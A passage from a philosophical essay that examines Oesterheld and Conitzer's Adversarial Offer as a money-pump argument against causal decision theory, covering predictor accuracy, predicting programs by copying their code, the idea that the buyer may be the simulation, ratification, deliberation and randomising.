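Most of these schemes depend on a predictor, so a causal theorist could reply that nobody can predict careful followers of CDT well enough to exploit them. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that this would be the most convincing defence if it were true, but they answer that the seller in the Adversarial Offer only has to predict slightly better than chance.

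### The accuracy threshold

Suppose the seller predicts with accuracy 1/2 + e, whichever box the buyer takes, and puts M dollars instead of $3 in each box she predicts he won't buy. The scheme must then meet two conditions.

- The buyer must want a box. As before, he gives at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more of being full, so that box has a U-value of at least M/2 − 1 dollars. This is positive if M is more than 2.
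- The seller must make a profit. The box he buys is full with probability 1/2 − e, so it contains (1/2 − e) × M dollars on average. This is less than the $1 price if M is less than 2/(1 − 2e).

Any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e) therefore works. If e is 0.1, the seller is right 60% of the time and the upper limit is $2.50. With a prize of $2.25, the better box has a U-value of at least $0.125, but the box she sells contains 0.4 × $2.25 = $0.90 on average, so she makes an average of $0.10 per sale.

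Her average profit is highest when the prize is just above $2, where it approaches 2e dollars.

| Seller's accuracy | Prizes that work | Limit on average profit per sale |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2 to $2.04 | $0.02 |
| 60% | $2 to $2.50 | $0.20 |
| 75% | $2 to $4 | $0.50 |
| 90% | $2 to $10 | $0.80 |

A follower of CDT always buys one of the two boxes, so a seller who chose at random which box to leave empty would be right half the time. To be safe from every seller who predicts better than that, the buyer has to be completely unpredictable.

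Oesterheld and Conitzer consider only two boxes, but adding boxes lowers the accuracy the seller needs. Suppose there are n boxes at $1 each, the buyer may take one, and the seller puts M dollars in every box except the one she predicts he will take. The buyer's credences about which box she predicted add up to at most 1, so he must give at least one box a probability of 1 − 1/n or more of being full. He will buy a box if M is more than n/(n − 1). If the seller's accuracy is a, she makes a profit on average if M is less than 1/(1 − a). Some prize meets both conditions whenever a is greater than 1/n. With ten boxes and an accuracy of only 20%, any prize between $1.11 and $1.25 works.

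The seller also needs evidence that the buyer can't use himself, because being right more than half the time overall isn't enough. Suppose 60% of buyers choose B1, and the seller always predicts B1. She is right 60% of the time, but B2 is always full, and a buyer who works this out will take it. Suppose instead that half of the buyers belong to a group in which 70% choose B1, and half to a group in which 70% choose B2. By predicting each group's usual choice, she is right 70% of the time, whichever box the buyer chooses. But a buyer who learned which group he was in would know which box she had probably left empty, and would buy the other. Neal makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem, where a philosophy student who knows how philosophy students usually choose can work out what is in the opaque box.

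The Adversarial Offer is easier to set up than Newcomb Insurance because the seller's accuracy doesn't affect the buyer's U-values. Newcomb Insurance works only if the agent trusts the predictor. But the buyer's loss in the Adversarial Offer counts against CDT only if he knows how accurate the seller is. Otherwise, he might have lost because he was misinformed.

### How predictable are people?

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that most people are somewhat predictable even when others can use this against them. Their evidence is that most rock-paper-scissors players follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. As of October 2020, one online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. Such programs predict a player's next throw from their earlier throws, using data from other players.

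If a third of those rounds were draws, the program won about 41% of the rounds and lost about 26%. It wins when it correctly predicts the throw, so its accuracy would be 41%, compared with 33% for guessing. A seller with that accuracy could profit from an Adversarial Offer with three boxes, using any prize between $1.50 and about $1.70.

This is better evidence about ordinary people than about careful followers of CDT. The program also had a record of each player's earlier throws, whereas a seller who makes a single offer may know little about the buyer. If Neal is right that indecision can make a choice effectively random, a buyer who kept deliberating until the last moment might be safe. But a buyer who took whichever box looked better after a minute's thought would not be safe if the seller had some idea which box that would be.

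A causal theorist could say that a predictable person isn't following CDT. Following it would mean choosing the option with the highest U-value and also either out-thinking the seller often enough or acting randomly enough. Many people who try to follow CDT would then fail, and the theory would not tell them how to choose.

### Running the buyer's code

This reply is harder to defend if the buyer is a computer program. Suppose the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output, and the seller has its source code. She can predict its choice as follows:

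1. She makes a copy of the program.
2. She gives the copy the same description of the offer that the original will receive.
3. She sees which box the copy chooses, leaves that box empty and puts $3 in the other.

The seller can run a copy of the agent's program without understanding how it works, and leave empty whichever box the copy chooses. The original will choose the same box, so it will pay $1 for an empty box every time and lose money with certainty, not just on average.

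Neal agrees that it would be easy to predict an AI running on an ordinary digital computer, because such computers allow exact copying. A copy on a faster machine could finish before the original began. He doubts that anyone could predict a person this way, since quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a brain's physical state. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that an atom-by-atom copy could, at least in principle, be used to predict any physical agent that chooses deterministically.

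A causal theorist might say that a program can't follow CDT if the seller knows its code, but Oesterheld and Conitzer find this conclusion unsatisfactory, and it does seem hard to accept. The program might list its options, assign credences to the seller's predictions, calculate each option's U-value and choose the option with the highest. Copying the file changes none of these steps, so it would be strange if the program stopped following CDT because the seller had obtained its code.

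The causal theorist could instead say that CDT isn't meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that we would still need a decision theory for predictable agents, including artificial ones.

A better argument that an *ideal* agent can't be in this position uses the simplified Adversarial Offer in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which has two options. One pays 1/2 for certain. The other, the gamble, pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain 1/2 when run on this problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is deterministic, always chooses the best option and knows every logical truth, including what its own program will output. If it knows that it will take the certain 1/2, the gamble is worth 1, so it gambles. If it knows that it will gamble, the gamble is worth 0, so it takes the certain 1/2. In both cases it does what it knew it would not do, so no such agent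 can exist.

This helps the causal theorist only a little. The contradiction arises because the agent must know its output before it chooses, but a real program usually doesn't know its output until it finishes calculating. While it is still uncertain, it can assign credences to the seller's predictions and compare U-values, and the seller can exploit the result.

Sharing source code can also be risky for agents that don't follow CDT. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a researcher who uses access to source code to extract money from a stock-trading AI that follows EDT.

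### Noise, hidden inputs and simulating the seller

A program may also make random choices. A language model, for example, usually picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates. If a formula generates the random numbers and the seller has copied its starting value, her copy will make the same choices as the original. If the numbers come from a source she can't reproduce, running a copy shows her only one choice the program might make.

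Suppose a program buys B1 80% of the time and B2 20% of the time. If the seller runs it once and predicts the same result, she will be right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). She could also run it several times and predict the majority result, as Neal suggests for a predictor whose simulations are imperfect. Three runs raise her accuracy to about 74%. With very many runs, she would always predict B1 and be right 80% of the time. With $3 prizes, her average profit is $0.04 with one run, $0.21 with three and $0.40 with very many. Running copies is useless only if the program is equally likely to buy either box. Under CDT, a program that knew it was more likely to buy B1 would prefer B2, so this example requires a program that doesn't know its own odds.

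Hidden inputs can protect a program in a similar way. In Neal's example of perfect prediction, the AI deliberates in an artificial environment, without a camera or other connection to the outside world. If a program buys B1 whenever a number it receives on Tuesday is even, and the seller has no idea what the number will be, running a copy on Sunday won't help her predict the choice. But most inputs won't split the program's choices so evenly between the boxes. She can run the copy on many likely inputs, and if it chooses one box noticeably more often than the other, she can still make money.

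The program cannot find out which box is empty by simulating the seller. She predicts its choice by running it, so the simulated seller would run a copy of the program, which would simulate the seller again, and so on without end. If the program stops simulating after a fixed time and chooses in some other way, the seller's copy will do the same, and she will see which box it chooses.

A cleverer program wouldn't escape this problem. If it could always work out which box the seller had left empty and buy the other one, it would always choose differently from her copy, which is impossible if they are the same deterministic program with the same inputs. The program can gain an advantage only if the seller can't finish running her copy. She has to finish before she fills the boxes, so if the program deliberates for longer than she can wait, she must predict its choice in some less reliable way.

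### Could the buyer be the simulation?

If the seller predicts by running a copy of the buyer, the buyer may not know whether he is the original or the copy. Neal's defence of CDT in Newcomb Insurance relied on this uncertainty. He extends the defence to any nearly perfect prediction of a person, because he thinks it would require simulating that person's thoughts in detail. He assumes functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, not what it is made of, so the simulated person would be conscious too.

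In Newcomb's problem, CDT can recommend one-boxing if the agent thinks it may be the predictor's simulation. If the agent is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If the agent is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. With a credence of one half in each, the U-value of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

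Neal again assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's winnings. If the agent cared only about itself, its choice would matter to it only if it were the real one, so CDT would recommend taking both boxes as usual. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a simulated agent that has nearly the same thoughts as the real agent and can't rule out being the real one.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the idea to less accurate predictors. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin. On tails she simulates the agent and acts on the result, and on heads she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. She is right 75% of the time. The agent should have credence 1/4 or 1/3 that it is the simulation, depending on which of two disputed views about such credences is correct. One-boxing then has a U-value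 about $249,000 or $333,000 higher than two-boxing, respectively, so CDT still recommends one-boxing.

Neither Neal nor Cooper and colleagues work out what this reasoning recommends in the Adversarial Offer. The calculation below assumes that the seller's simulation is perfect, that the buyer gives a credence of one half to being the simulation, and that he cares about the real buyer's money in both cases. Under CDT, he treats the other copy's choice as fixed, so his options have the following U-values.

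| Choice he expects from the other copy | Buy B1 | Buy B2 | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$1 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$1 |
| Buy nothing | +$1 | +$1 | $0 |

In the first row, if he is real and buys B2, he gains $2, because the simulation chose B1 and the seller therefore filled B2. If he is the simulation and chooses B2, the seller fills B1, and the real buyer gains $2 by buying it. Choosing nothing gains him nothing if he is real. But if he is the simulation and chooses nothing, the seller fills both boxes and the real buyer gains $2, so the average gain from choosing nothing is $1.

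Whatever the buyer decides, he should expect the other copy to do the same, which makes another choice look better. If he decides on B1, B2 looks better by $3. If he decides to buy nothing, either box looks better by $1. The possibility of being a simulation therefore doesn't give him a stable reason to refuse.

It does undermine the proof that CDT always recommends buying a box. If the buyer thinks the other copy is equally likely to buy B1 or B2, each box has a U-value of $0.50 and buying nothing has a U-value of $1. An undecided buyer may therefore have a new reason to refuse. But he loses that reason once he is confident he will refuse, because he then expects the other copy to refuse too.

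The same thing happens if the seller is only 75% accurate. Suppose she runs the simulation five times out of eight and otherwise picks one of the three predictions at random. On the view that gave 1/3 in the coin-toss case, the buyer's credence that he is the simulation should be 5/13. If he expects the other copy to buy B1, the U-values are $1.77 for B2, $0.77 for buying nothing and −$0.54 for B1. If he expects it to buy nothing, they are $1 for each box and $0 for buying nothing.

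Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of reasoning permits an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen in advance. But they let the agent randomise, and they note that their version of CDT works badly when the agent can't. A deterministic program whose copy always makes the same choice can't randomise.

The simulation defence also doesn't cover many sellers. Neal claims only that *nearly perfect* prediction requires a detailed simulation, but the Adversarial Offer needs an accuracy only slightly above one half. If a seller relies on statistics about earlier buyers, he doesn't create a copy of the current buyer, so the buyer can be sure that he is real. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with any prediction that is certain to match its choice, even if nobody runs a simulation. This would extend the defence to some of these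 sellers, but the buyer would still face choices like those in the table.

### Learning agents and language models

An artificial agent may learn from its results instead of calculating U-values in advance. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about "value-based" learners, which estimate the value of each action from the rewards it has brought. If the environment responds to the learner's policy, such a learner can converge only on a ratifiable policy. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest U-value once the agent is certain of choosing it. Refusing both boxes in the Adversarial Offer isn't ratifiable, so a value-based learner can't converge on it.

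Suppose a learner nearly always refuses but occasionally buys a box to find out what happens. A seller who predicts its general policy will expect it to refuse and will fill both boxes, so each trial purchase earns $2 and the learner starts buying more often. The seller then changes her prediction and leaves the box the learner usually buys empty.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* describes learners that avoid this trap in the simplified offer. In each round, such a learner makes a choice and estimates how much it will earn. It also considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The learner must meet two requirements:

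- Its estimates must not be higher, on average in the long run, than what it actually earns.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner's own estimate, the learner must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the results fall short of the promises.

One hypothesis recommends the certain 1/2 and promises a reward of 1/2. That promise always holds, so the learner can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. From some point on, the learner's estimate must be at least 1/2, and its average earnings must match its estimates. Gambling always earns 0, because the gamble pays only if the program chooses the other option. So the learner must take the certain 1/2 in nearly every round. More generally, these learners avoid Dutch books in the long run, although they may lose money at first.

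These learners succeed partly because the payoff in the simplified offer depends on what the program does in that round, so a trial gamble fails like any other. A seller who predicts only the program's general policy doesn't foresee trial purchases, and so rewards them. A seller who wants a learner to keep buying may therefore do better with a less exact prediction.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) asks language models multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems and measures how often two models give the same answer. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time. If two models agreed much more often, a seller could use one to predict the other without having the second model's code. But a model loses nothing whichever answer it gives, so these questions don't test whether it would keep paying for empty boxes.

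## Ratification, deliberation and randomising as defences of causal decision theory

A causal theorist may accept that the seller predicts well enough but object to how the buyer deliberates. In the original argument, the buyer compares the boxes using his credences at one moment and buys whichever looks better. But leaning towards a box is evidence about what the seller predicted, and it seems careless to pay before considering it. Several versions of CDT require him to consider it first. Depending on the version, he must rule out choices he would immediately want to reverse, keep deliberating until his credences settle, or remain undecided. Other causal theorists would let him toss a coin.

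### None of the three options is ratifiable

In the early 1980s, a popular repair to CDT was to require that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is certain of making it. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice in Newcomb's problem, but no choice is ratifiable in the Adversarial Offer. If the buyer is certain that he will take one box, he would rather have the other. If he is certain that he will refuse, he would rather buy, because the seller has probably filled both boxes. He would want to switch however the seller's mistaken predictions are divided, since the option he would switch to always has a U-value of at least $1.25.

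Refusing is unratifiable only because of what the seller does when she predicts it. If she instead left both boxes empty whenever she predicted a refusal, a buyer who was certain he would refuse would think each box at most 25% likely to be full, and refusing would be ratifiable. But a buyer who refuses gets $0 under either rule, so ratifiability makes the verdict on refusing depend on the contents of boxes he never opens. A causal theorist will reply that those contents matter because the buyer could have had them.

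If CDT permits only ratifiable options, it gives the buyer no permissible option. Brian Skyrms found a more serious problem, which Schwarz illustrates in *Back to ratificationism?* with two opaque boxes, one black and one white. If an almost perfect predictor predicted that the agent would open the black box, the black box holds $2 and the white box holds $1,000,000. If she predicted the white box, the white box holds $1 and the black box holds $1,000. The agent may also open neither box and receive one cent, and if she predicted this, both boxes are empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable option, although anyone who opens a box is almost certain to get at least a dollar.

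### Deliberating until the credences settle

Skyrms proposed that CDT should describe how an agent's beliefs change during deliberation. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce developed versions of this idea, now called deliberational CDT. Solomon, who defends the approach in a 2025 paper, describes the process as a loop:

1. Calculate the U-value of each option from the agent's current credences.
2. Raise the agent's credence that it will take the option with the highest U-value, and lower its credence in the others.
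3. Update its credences about the prediction to match.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

We can run this loop on the Adversarial Offer, starting with the earlier buyer who leans towards B1. Let x1 be his credence that he will buy B1. If the seller's two possible mistakes are equally likely, the U-value of B1 is 1.625 − 1.875 × x1 dollars. The same formula gives the U-value of B2, with his credence that he will buy B2 in place of x1. Suppose that in each round he lowers each of his three credences by a tenth of its value and adds the total to his credence in the best option.

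| Round | Will buy B1 | Will buy B2 | Will buy nothing | U-value of B1 | U-value of B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 28.0% | 12.0% | $0.50 | $1.10 |
| 1 | 54.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | $0.61 | $0.97 |
| 2 | 48.6% | 41.7% | 9.7% | $0.71 | $0.84 |
| 3 | 43.7% | 47.5% | 8.7% | $0.80 | $0.73 |
| 4 | 49.4% | 42.8% | 7.9% | $0.70 | $0.82 |

B2 is the better box until the third round, when B1 becomes better, and after that the better box keeps changing. Refusing is never the best option, so it loses a tenth of its remaining credence every round and falls below 1% after 24 rounds. With steps of a fixed size, the credences for the boxes keep swinging around one half. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that such swings die out if the agent's adjustments shrink over time, or if deliberation is continuous.

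The buyer then reaches an equilibrium, with a credence of one half in buying each box and zero in refusing. This result doesn't depend on the size of the steps. At an equilibrium, all the options the buyer thinks it might take must have the same U-value, and the U-value of refusing is always at least $0.50 lower than that of buying the better box.

If the seller still sometimes predicts a refusal by mistake, each box has a U-value of $0.69 at this point. But a seller who understands deliberational CDT will know that the buyer won't refuse, so her only mistake will be to predict the wrong box. His credence that each box is full is then one half, and each has a U-value of $0.50. If she predicts which box he buys with her usual accuracy, he still loses $0.25 on average.

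Deliberation works much better in Andy Egan's Murder Lesion problem, which Armendt discusses. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a good shot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. She begins fairly sure that she won't shoot and therefore that she doesn't have the lesion, so shooting has the higher U-value. Egan concludes that CDT wrongly tells her to shoot. Armendt replies that this advice was based on her initial beliefs. Once she expects to shoot, she also expects to miss, and CDT then recommends not shooting.

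That reply doesn't work for the Adversarial Offer. The buyer's beliefs also change as he deliberates, but whatever he believes, one of the boxes has a higher U-value than refusing. Deliberation can therefore change which box he prefers, but it can't make him prefer to refuse.

Another of Egan's cases, Psycho Button, shows the same contrast. Pressing a button kills all psychopaths, and the agent believes that only a psychopath would press it. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, gives pressing a value of 10 if the agent isn't a psychopath and −90 if it is, and gives doing nothing a value of 0. The two options have equal U-values when the agent is 10% confident that it is a psychopath, so it ends up 90% inclined to do nothing. In the Frustrater, where the agent can take either of two boxes or a safe $40 envelope, Solomon finds that deliberation instead drives the agent's credence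 in taking the envelope to zero. The Adversarial Offer, like the Frustrater, has a second risky option, so doubts about one box make the other box look better, rather than the safe choice.

The result also fits badly with a motive for this kind of theory. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and that standard CDT meets this requirement while standard EDT doesn't. But the buyer seems to foresee regretting his purchase, at least in the everyday sense of regret, however long he deliberates.

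Armendt thinks an agent facing options with equal U-values simply "picks" one of them. On another reading, which Solomon also considers, the equilibrium credences are the probabilities with which some random process selects the act. Both readings allow the buyer to buy a box, but they differ on whether the seller can foresee which one.

A follower of deliberational CDT should pay the $0.20 fee in Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out if the seller can predict his pick, because on Monday he expects to deliberate on Tuesday, reach the equilibrium and lose $0.25 on average. If she can't predict it, he expects to gain at least $0.50 and shouldn't pay the fee.

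### Schwarz's case for remaining undecided

In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz objects to the name "orthodox CDT" for the view that an agent should maximise expected utility using its credences from before deliberation. He says he knows nobody who has defended this view and suggests calling it "strawman CDT". Gallow replies in a comment that the orthodox view concerns the agent's utilities at whatever time we ask about, and that Armendt, among others, defends it. Schwarz accepts this, provided that the time that matters in practice is the time of choice.

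None of the buyer's three options is best at the time of choice, so on this view he should remain undecided. Schwarz treats indecision as a real mental state that leads to an act through a process that looks random to the agent. The agent controls how inclined it is towards each option, but something below conscious reasoning determines which one it takes.

Suppose the buyer is evenly undecided between the boxes, and the seller can't foresee which he will take. If she predicted a purchase, exactly one box is full and he has an even chance of getting it, so he makes $0.50 on average (0.5 × $3 − $1). Deciding on a particular box would also have a U-value of $0.50, so he has no reason to stop being undecided. He shouldn't pay the opt-out fee, and as Schwarz points out, he does better than a follower of EDT who refuses both offers.

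But Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that the seller is 75% accurate whichever box the buyer chooses, and that he has no way of randomising that she can't predict. If we take this to cover indecision, she can foresee how his indecision will end, and he loses $0.25 on average by remaining undecided between the boxes. Because he doesn't know which box he will end up with, each has a U-value of at least $0.50. A firm decision to buy either one therefore looks at least $0.75 better than remaining undecided, but once he has made that decision, the other box looks better.

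Leaning partly towards refusing doesn't produce an equilibrium either. If the seller foresees the outcome, any mixture of buying and refusing earns at most $0 on average, but one of the boxes always has a U-value of $0.50 or more. So the buyer always has a reason to change his state of mind.

This conflicts with Skyrms's model, which always finds an equilibrium. Skyrms calculates the value of being undecided by averaging the U-values of the options, weighted by the agent's inclinations, which gives $0.50 in the Adversarial Offer. Schwarz rejects this average when somebody can foresee how the indecision ends, because the agent can then expect to do worse than the average. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that for many of Egan's cases, the mixed decisions that Arntzenius and David Wallace recommend depend on incorrect expected utilities. He tentatively prefers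 Joyce's version, which leads to a similar process of deliberation.

If the buyer treated being undecided as a fourth option, worth −$0.25 whatever the seller predicted, the loop would reject it in favour of the boxes and settle on a credence of one half in each. But that seems to be the same state of indecision it has just rejected. Gallow raises this problem for Death in Damascus, where the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't a further option, but thinks it can still be the solution to a decision problem, and that its value must then include any penalty for being undecided.

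### What to do when nothing is stable

Schwarz isn't sure what an agent should do when no choice or state of indecision is stable. Perhaps every option is irrational, or decision theory gives no guidance, or it is indeterminate which options are permissible. He also considers adding a backup rule for such problems.

To show why we might want one, he imagines that Death foresees straightforward decisions with 60% accuracy but always foresees how indecision will end. A man who firmly decides on either city has a 40% chance of survival, but he will certainly die if he remains undecided. Neither decision is ratifiable, but making one seems much better than staying undecided. Whichever city the man chooses, he will think the other would have given him a 60% chance of survival, but he can see that he would think the same about the first city if he switched.

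In the Adversarial Offer, we could similarly use a simple backup rule that compares what each unstable option is worth once the agent has chosen it. Buying either box is worth −$0.25 and refusing is worth $0, so the buyer should refuse. The rule wouldn't affect Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is stable there and CDT needs no backup.

This rule would give causal theorists what they want in both problems, but it compares V-values. They would have to explain why evidence about the prediction is irrelevant when a stable option exists and decisive when none does. Without an explanation, the rule looks like EDT with an exception for Newcomb's problem.

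Schwarz instead suggests comparing groups of options and looking for the best group that has nothing better outside it. He introduces the idea with Dionysos in Damascus, a case in which an agent chooses between three cities. Going to Aleppo or staying in Damascus means an unpleasant encounter with the god Dionysos, worth −1, if he predicted that city. Going to Homs means torture. But if Dionysos predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in the other two cities, which makes them worse than the torture. Homs is therefore ratifiable, but it is also terrible, and Schwarz is tempted to say that the agent should go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus.

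As a group, Aleppo and Damascus do much better than Homs. But the same method gives an awkward result in the Adversarial Offer. Suppose the buyer treats the options within a group as equally likely, and the seller's mistakes are evenly divided. "Buy one of the boxes" is then worth an average of $0.69, compared with $0.67 for the group of all three options. The rule would forbid refusing and, if the seller can foresee how indecision ends, would permit buying either box. The margin is small, and a different pattern of mistakes could reverse it. Still, the rule offers little support for Schwarz's intuition that refusing is better.

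If the buyer has no settled rule for Tuesday, what he should do on Monday depends on the probability, b, that he will buy a box. Leaving the offer open costs him an average of 0.25 × b dollars, so paying the $0.20 fee is worthwhile only if b is above 80%. On Schwarz's view, CDT does not recommend buying a box, so a buyer who paid the fee would be protecting himself against his own failure to follow CDT, and CDT would not have recommended both steps towards the sure loss.

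### Why CDT doesn't favour a coin

A coin seems to offer a simpler defence. The buyer can assign heads to B1 and tails to B2, toss the coin and buy the box it selects. If the seller predicted a purchase, one box contains $3. A fair coin whose result she couldn't foresee will select that box half the time, so the buyer makes 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. If she predicted a refusal, both boxes contain $3 and he makes $2. By comparison, buyers who choose a box themselves lose about $0.25 each on average.

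Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that CDT gives him no reason to prefer the coin. The toss doesn't change what is in the boxes, so its U-value is halfway between theirs. For the buyer who began the loop above, the U-values are $0.50 for B1, $1.10 for B2 and $0.80 for tossing, so a follower of CDT would buy B2 without tossing. When the boxes have equal U-values, tossing is exactly as good as buying either. A follower of EDT would strictly prefer to toss, because tossing has a V-value of at least $0.50, while buying a box directly has a V-value of −$0.25.

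If the coin cost five cents to use, a follower of CDT would never pay for it, even when he was evenly divided between the boxes. He would lose an average of $0.25 by choosing for himself, whereas the toss would have earned him an average of at least $0.45 after the fee.

Arif Ahmed uses a similar example against CDT, a variation on Death in Damascus in which the man can toss a coin that Death can't predict. Ahmed thinks it obvious that the man should toss the coin, and even be willing to pay to do so. Solomon, who calls the case Dicing with Death, isn't convinced and finds it plausible that the man should be indifferent about tossing it. If the man goes to Aleppo, his chance of dying is either 1 or 0, depending on Death's prediction. Tossing the coin makes it one half, which improves his position if Death is in Aleppo and worsens it if Death is in Damascus. Once he has deliberated, he considers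 these equally likely.

The same reasoning applies to the buyer. By his own estimate, his coin is as likely to lead him away from a full box as away from an empty one. This reasoning is consistent, but it assumes that he should ignore the connection between his choice and the prediction, an assumption that one-boxers reject, and it doesn't address the worry about losing money.

A follower of CDT can therefore use a coin only to break a tie, and nothing in ordinary CDT requires him to break ties that way. Oesterheld and Conitzer's example is a buyer who chooses in alphabetical order. He buys B1 whenever the boxes tie, and the seller can learn to leave it empty. (If he knows this about himself, the tie disappears, because expecting to buy B1 makes B2 look better. But that only sends him back to choosing whichever box looks better at the time.)

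The seller can also prevent the tie. If she always adds one cent to B1, a buyer who is evenly divided between the boxes will strictly prefer B1 and have no reason to toss a coin. Deliberational CDT handles this better. With the seller's mistakes divided as before, the loop settles at a credence of about 50.3% in buying B1 and 49.7% in buying B2. That small difference raises the probability that B1 is empty by just enough to offset the extra cent, so the buyer is indifferent again.

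Requiring ratifiability goes further and makes randomising compulsory. If the buyer can choose each box with probability one half, and the seller can't predict the result, randomising this way is his only ratifiable option in the original offer. He would make money on average, and she would have no reason to deal with him unless she changed the rules.

### Leaving the boxes empty when she predicts a coin toss

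Oesterheld and Conitzer describe several ways the seller could respond. The first is to put nothing in either box if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. She can't predict how the coin will land, but she may be able to predict that he will toss it, just as she predicts his other decisions.

Suppose she predicts with 75% accuracy which of four things he will do, and her three possible mistakes are equally likely. The prizes are still $3, and the U-values are as follows.

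| What the buyer is certain he will do | Buy B1 | Buy B2 | Toss a coin | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.50 | $1.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Buy B2 | $1.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Toss a coin | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |
| Buy nothing | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $0 |

None of the four options is best in its own row, so none is ratifiable. A buyer who is certain that he will toss would rather buy nothing, and one who is certain that he will buy nothing would rather buy a box by any method. A causal theorist therefore can't rely on randomising to supply a ratifiable option. Under deliberational CDT, deliberation can still stop with the buyer evenly divided between the two boxes, where each has a U-value of $0.50. But if he then picks one or tosses a coin, and the seller predicts this as reliably as anything else, he loses an average of $0.50.

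Ordinary CDT may survive this change. The proof that it always recommends buying a box relied on the buyer knowing that at least one box was full. If he thinks the seller probably expected him to randomise, he will think both are probably empty and refuse to buy.

A defender might call it unfair to punish the buyer for how he chooses instead of what he chooses. But the buyer can still decline to buy and lose nothing, so any loss is voluntary. The buyer might also try to make it unpredictable whether he will randomise. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a theorist who assumes this is always possible might as well say that problems like Newcomb's can't arise.

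The seller does need to foresee the toss itself, because samples of the buyer's behaviour aren't enough. Suppose the buyer is a program with an unpredictable source of random numbers, and the seller runs two copies of it. If both copies refuse, she fills both boxes. If both buy the same box, she fills only the other one, and if they do different things, she fills neither. The program can make its U-values equal by buying each box about 24% of the time and refusing about 53% of the time. Each box is then full with probability 1/3 and contains $1 on average, which is its price. This mixture is ratifiable, and the seller makes no money from it on average. Ratifiable mixtures exist quite generally when the predictor sees only a fixed number of samples, because small changes in the program's probabilities then make only small changes to its expected payoffs.

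### Watching for the toss and changing the prizes

The seller doesn't have to predict the coin toss if she can detect that the buyer is randomising. She fills the boxes according to the original rules, but empties them if she sees the buyer take out a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine her detecting the brain activity of someone silently reciting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". They don't think this is less realistic than predicting his choice.

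Tossing now *causes* the boxes to be empty, so its U-value is close to −$1 and CDT recommends against it. A much less reliable penalty would also work. Tossing never has a higher U-value than the better box, so even a small chance of being caught makes it strictly worse. That leaves the buyer with the original three options, and at least one of the boxes always has a U-value of $0.50 or more.

This defeats ordinary CDT, including versions that use a coin to break ties. It also leaves a theory that requires ratifiability with no option to recommend, because tossing costs a dollar and the other options are as unstable as before. Schwarz's view survives only if the buyer can remain undecided without the seller noticing or foreseeing the result. In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz suggests that an ideal agent might always have states of indecision available, so some option would always be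 ratifiable. But he isn't entirely convinced, and he asks what such an agent should do if somebody severely punished indecision.

Punishments for randomising have been part of the debate since 1985, when the philosopher Paul Weirich considered a version of Death in Damascus in which Death learns that the man has used a coin to decide where to go, and finds him wherever he is. Armendt regards a ban or penalty on randomising as a restrictive condition imposed from outside. But he also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options it didn't contain.

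Finally, the seller can go back to predicting the toss and raise the prizes. Suppose the buyer thinks it 70% likely that he will toss and 15% likely that he will buy each box directly. If her accuracy is the same as in the table, he thinks each box about 27% likely to be full. A box is then worth $0.80 to him if the prize is $3, so he refuses, but $1.33 if the prize is $5, so he buys. Whether he tosses or chooses a box himself, the one he gets has a 1/6 probability of being full. With the $5 prize it contains about $0.83 on average, so she makes an average of $0.17.

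This method works against followers of ordinary CDT who break ties with a coin. The seller doesn't have to watch them choose, but she has to know their credences well enough to set the prize. The method fails against a buyer who is already certain that he will toss the coin, because he agrees with her that each box has only a 1/6 probability of being full. He won't buy unless the prize is above $6, and with a prize that large she loses money.

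## Risk aversion, imprecise probabilities and choosing whole policies

Deliberation and coin tosses change how the buyer uses the formula for the U-value, but not the formula itself. A causal theorist could instead change the formula by giving bad outcomes extra weight, by replacing the buyer's single credence function with a set of them, or by evaluating not single acts but policies, which fix what the agent does at every choice point. A theorist who makes any of these changes in its usual form still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

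### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

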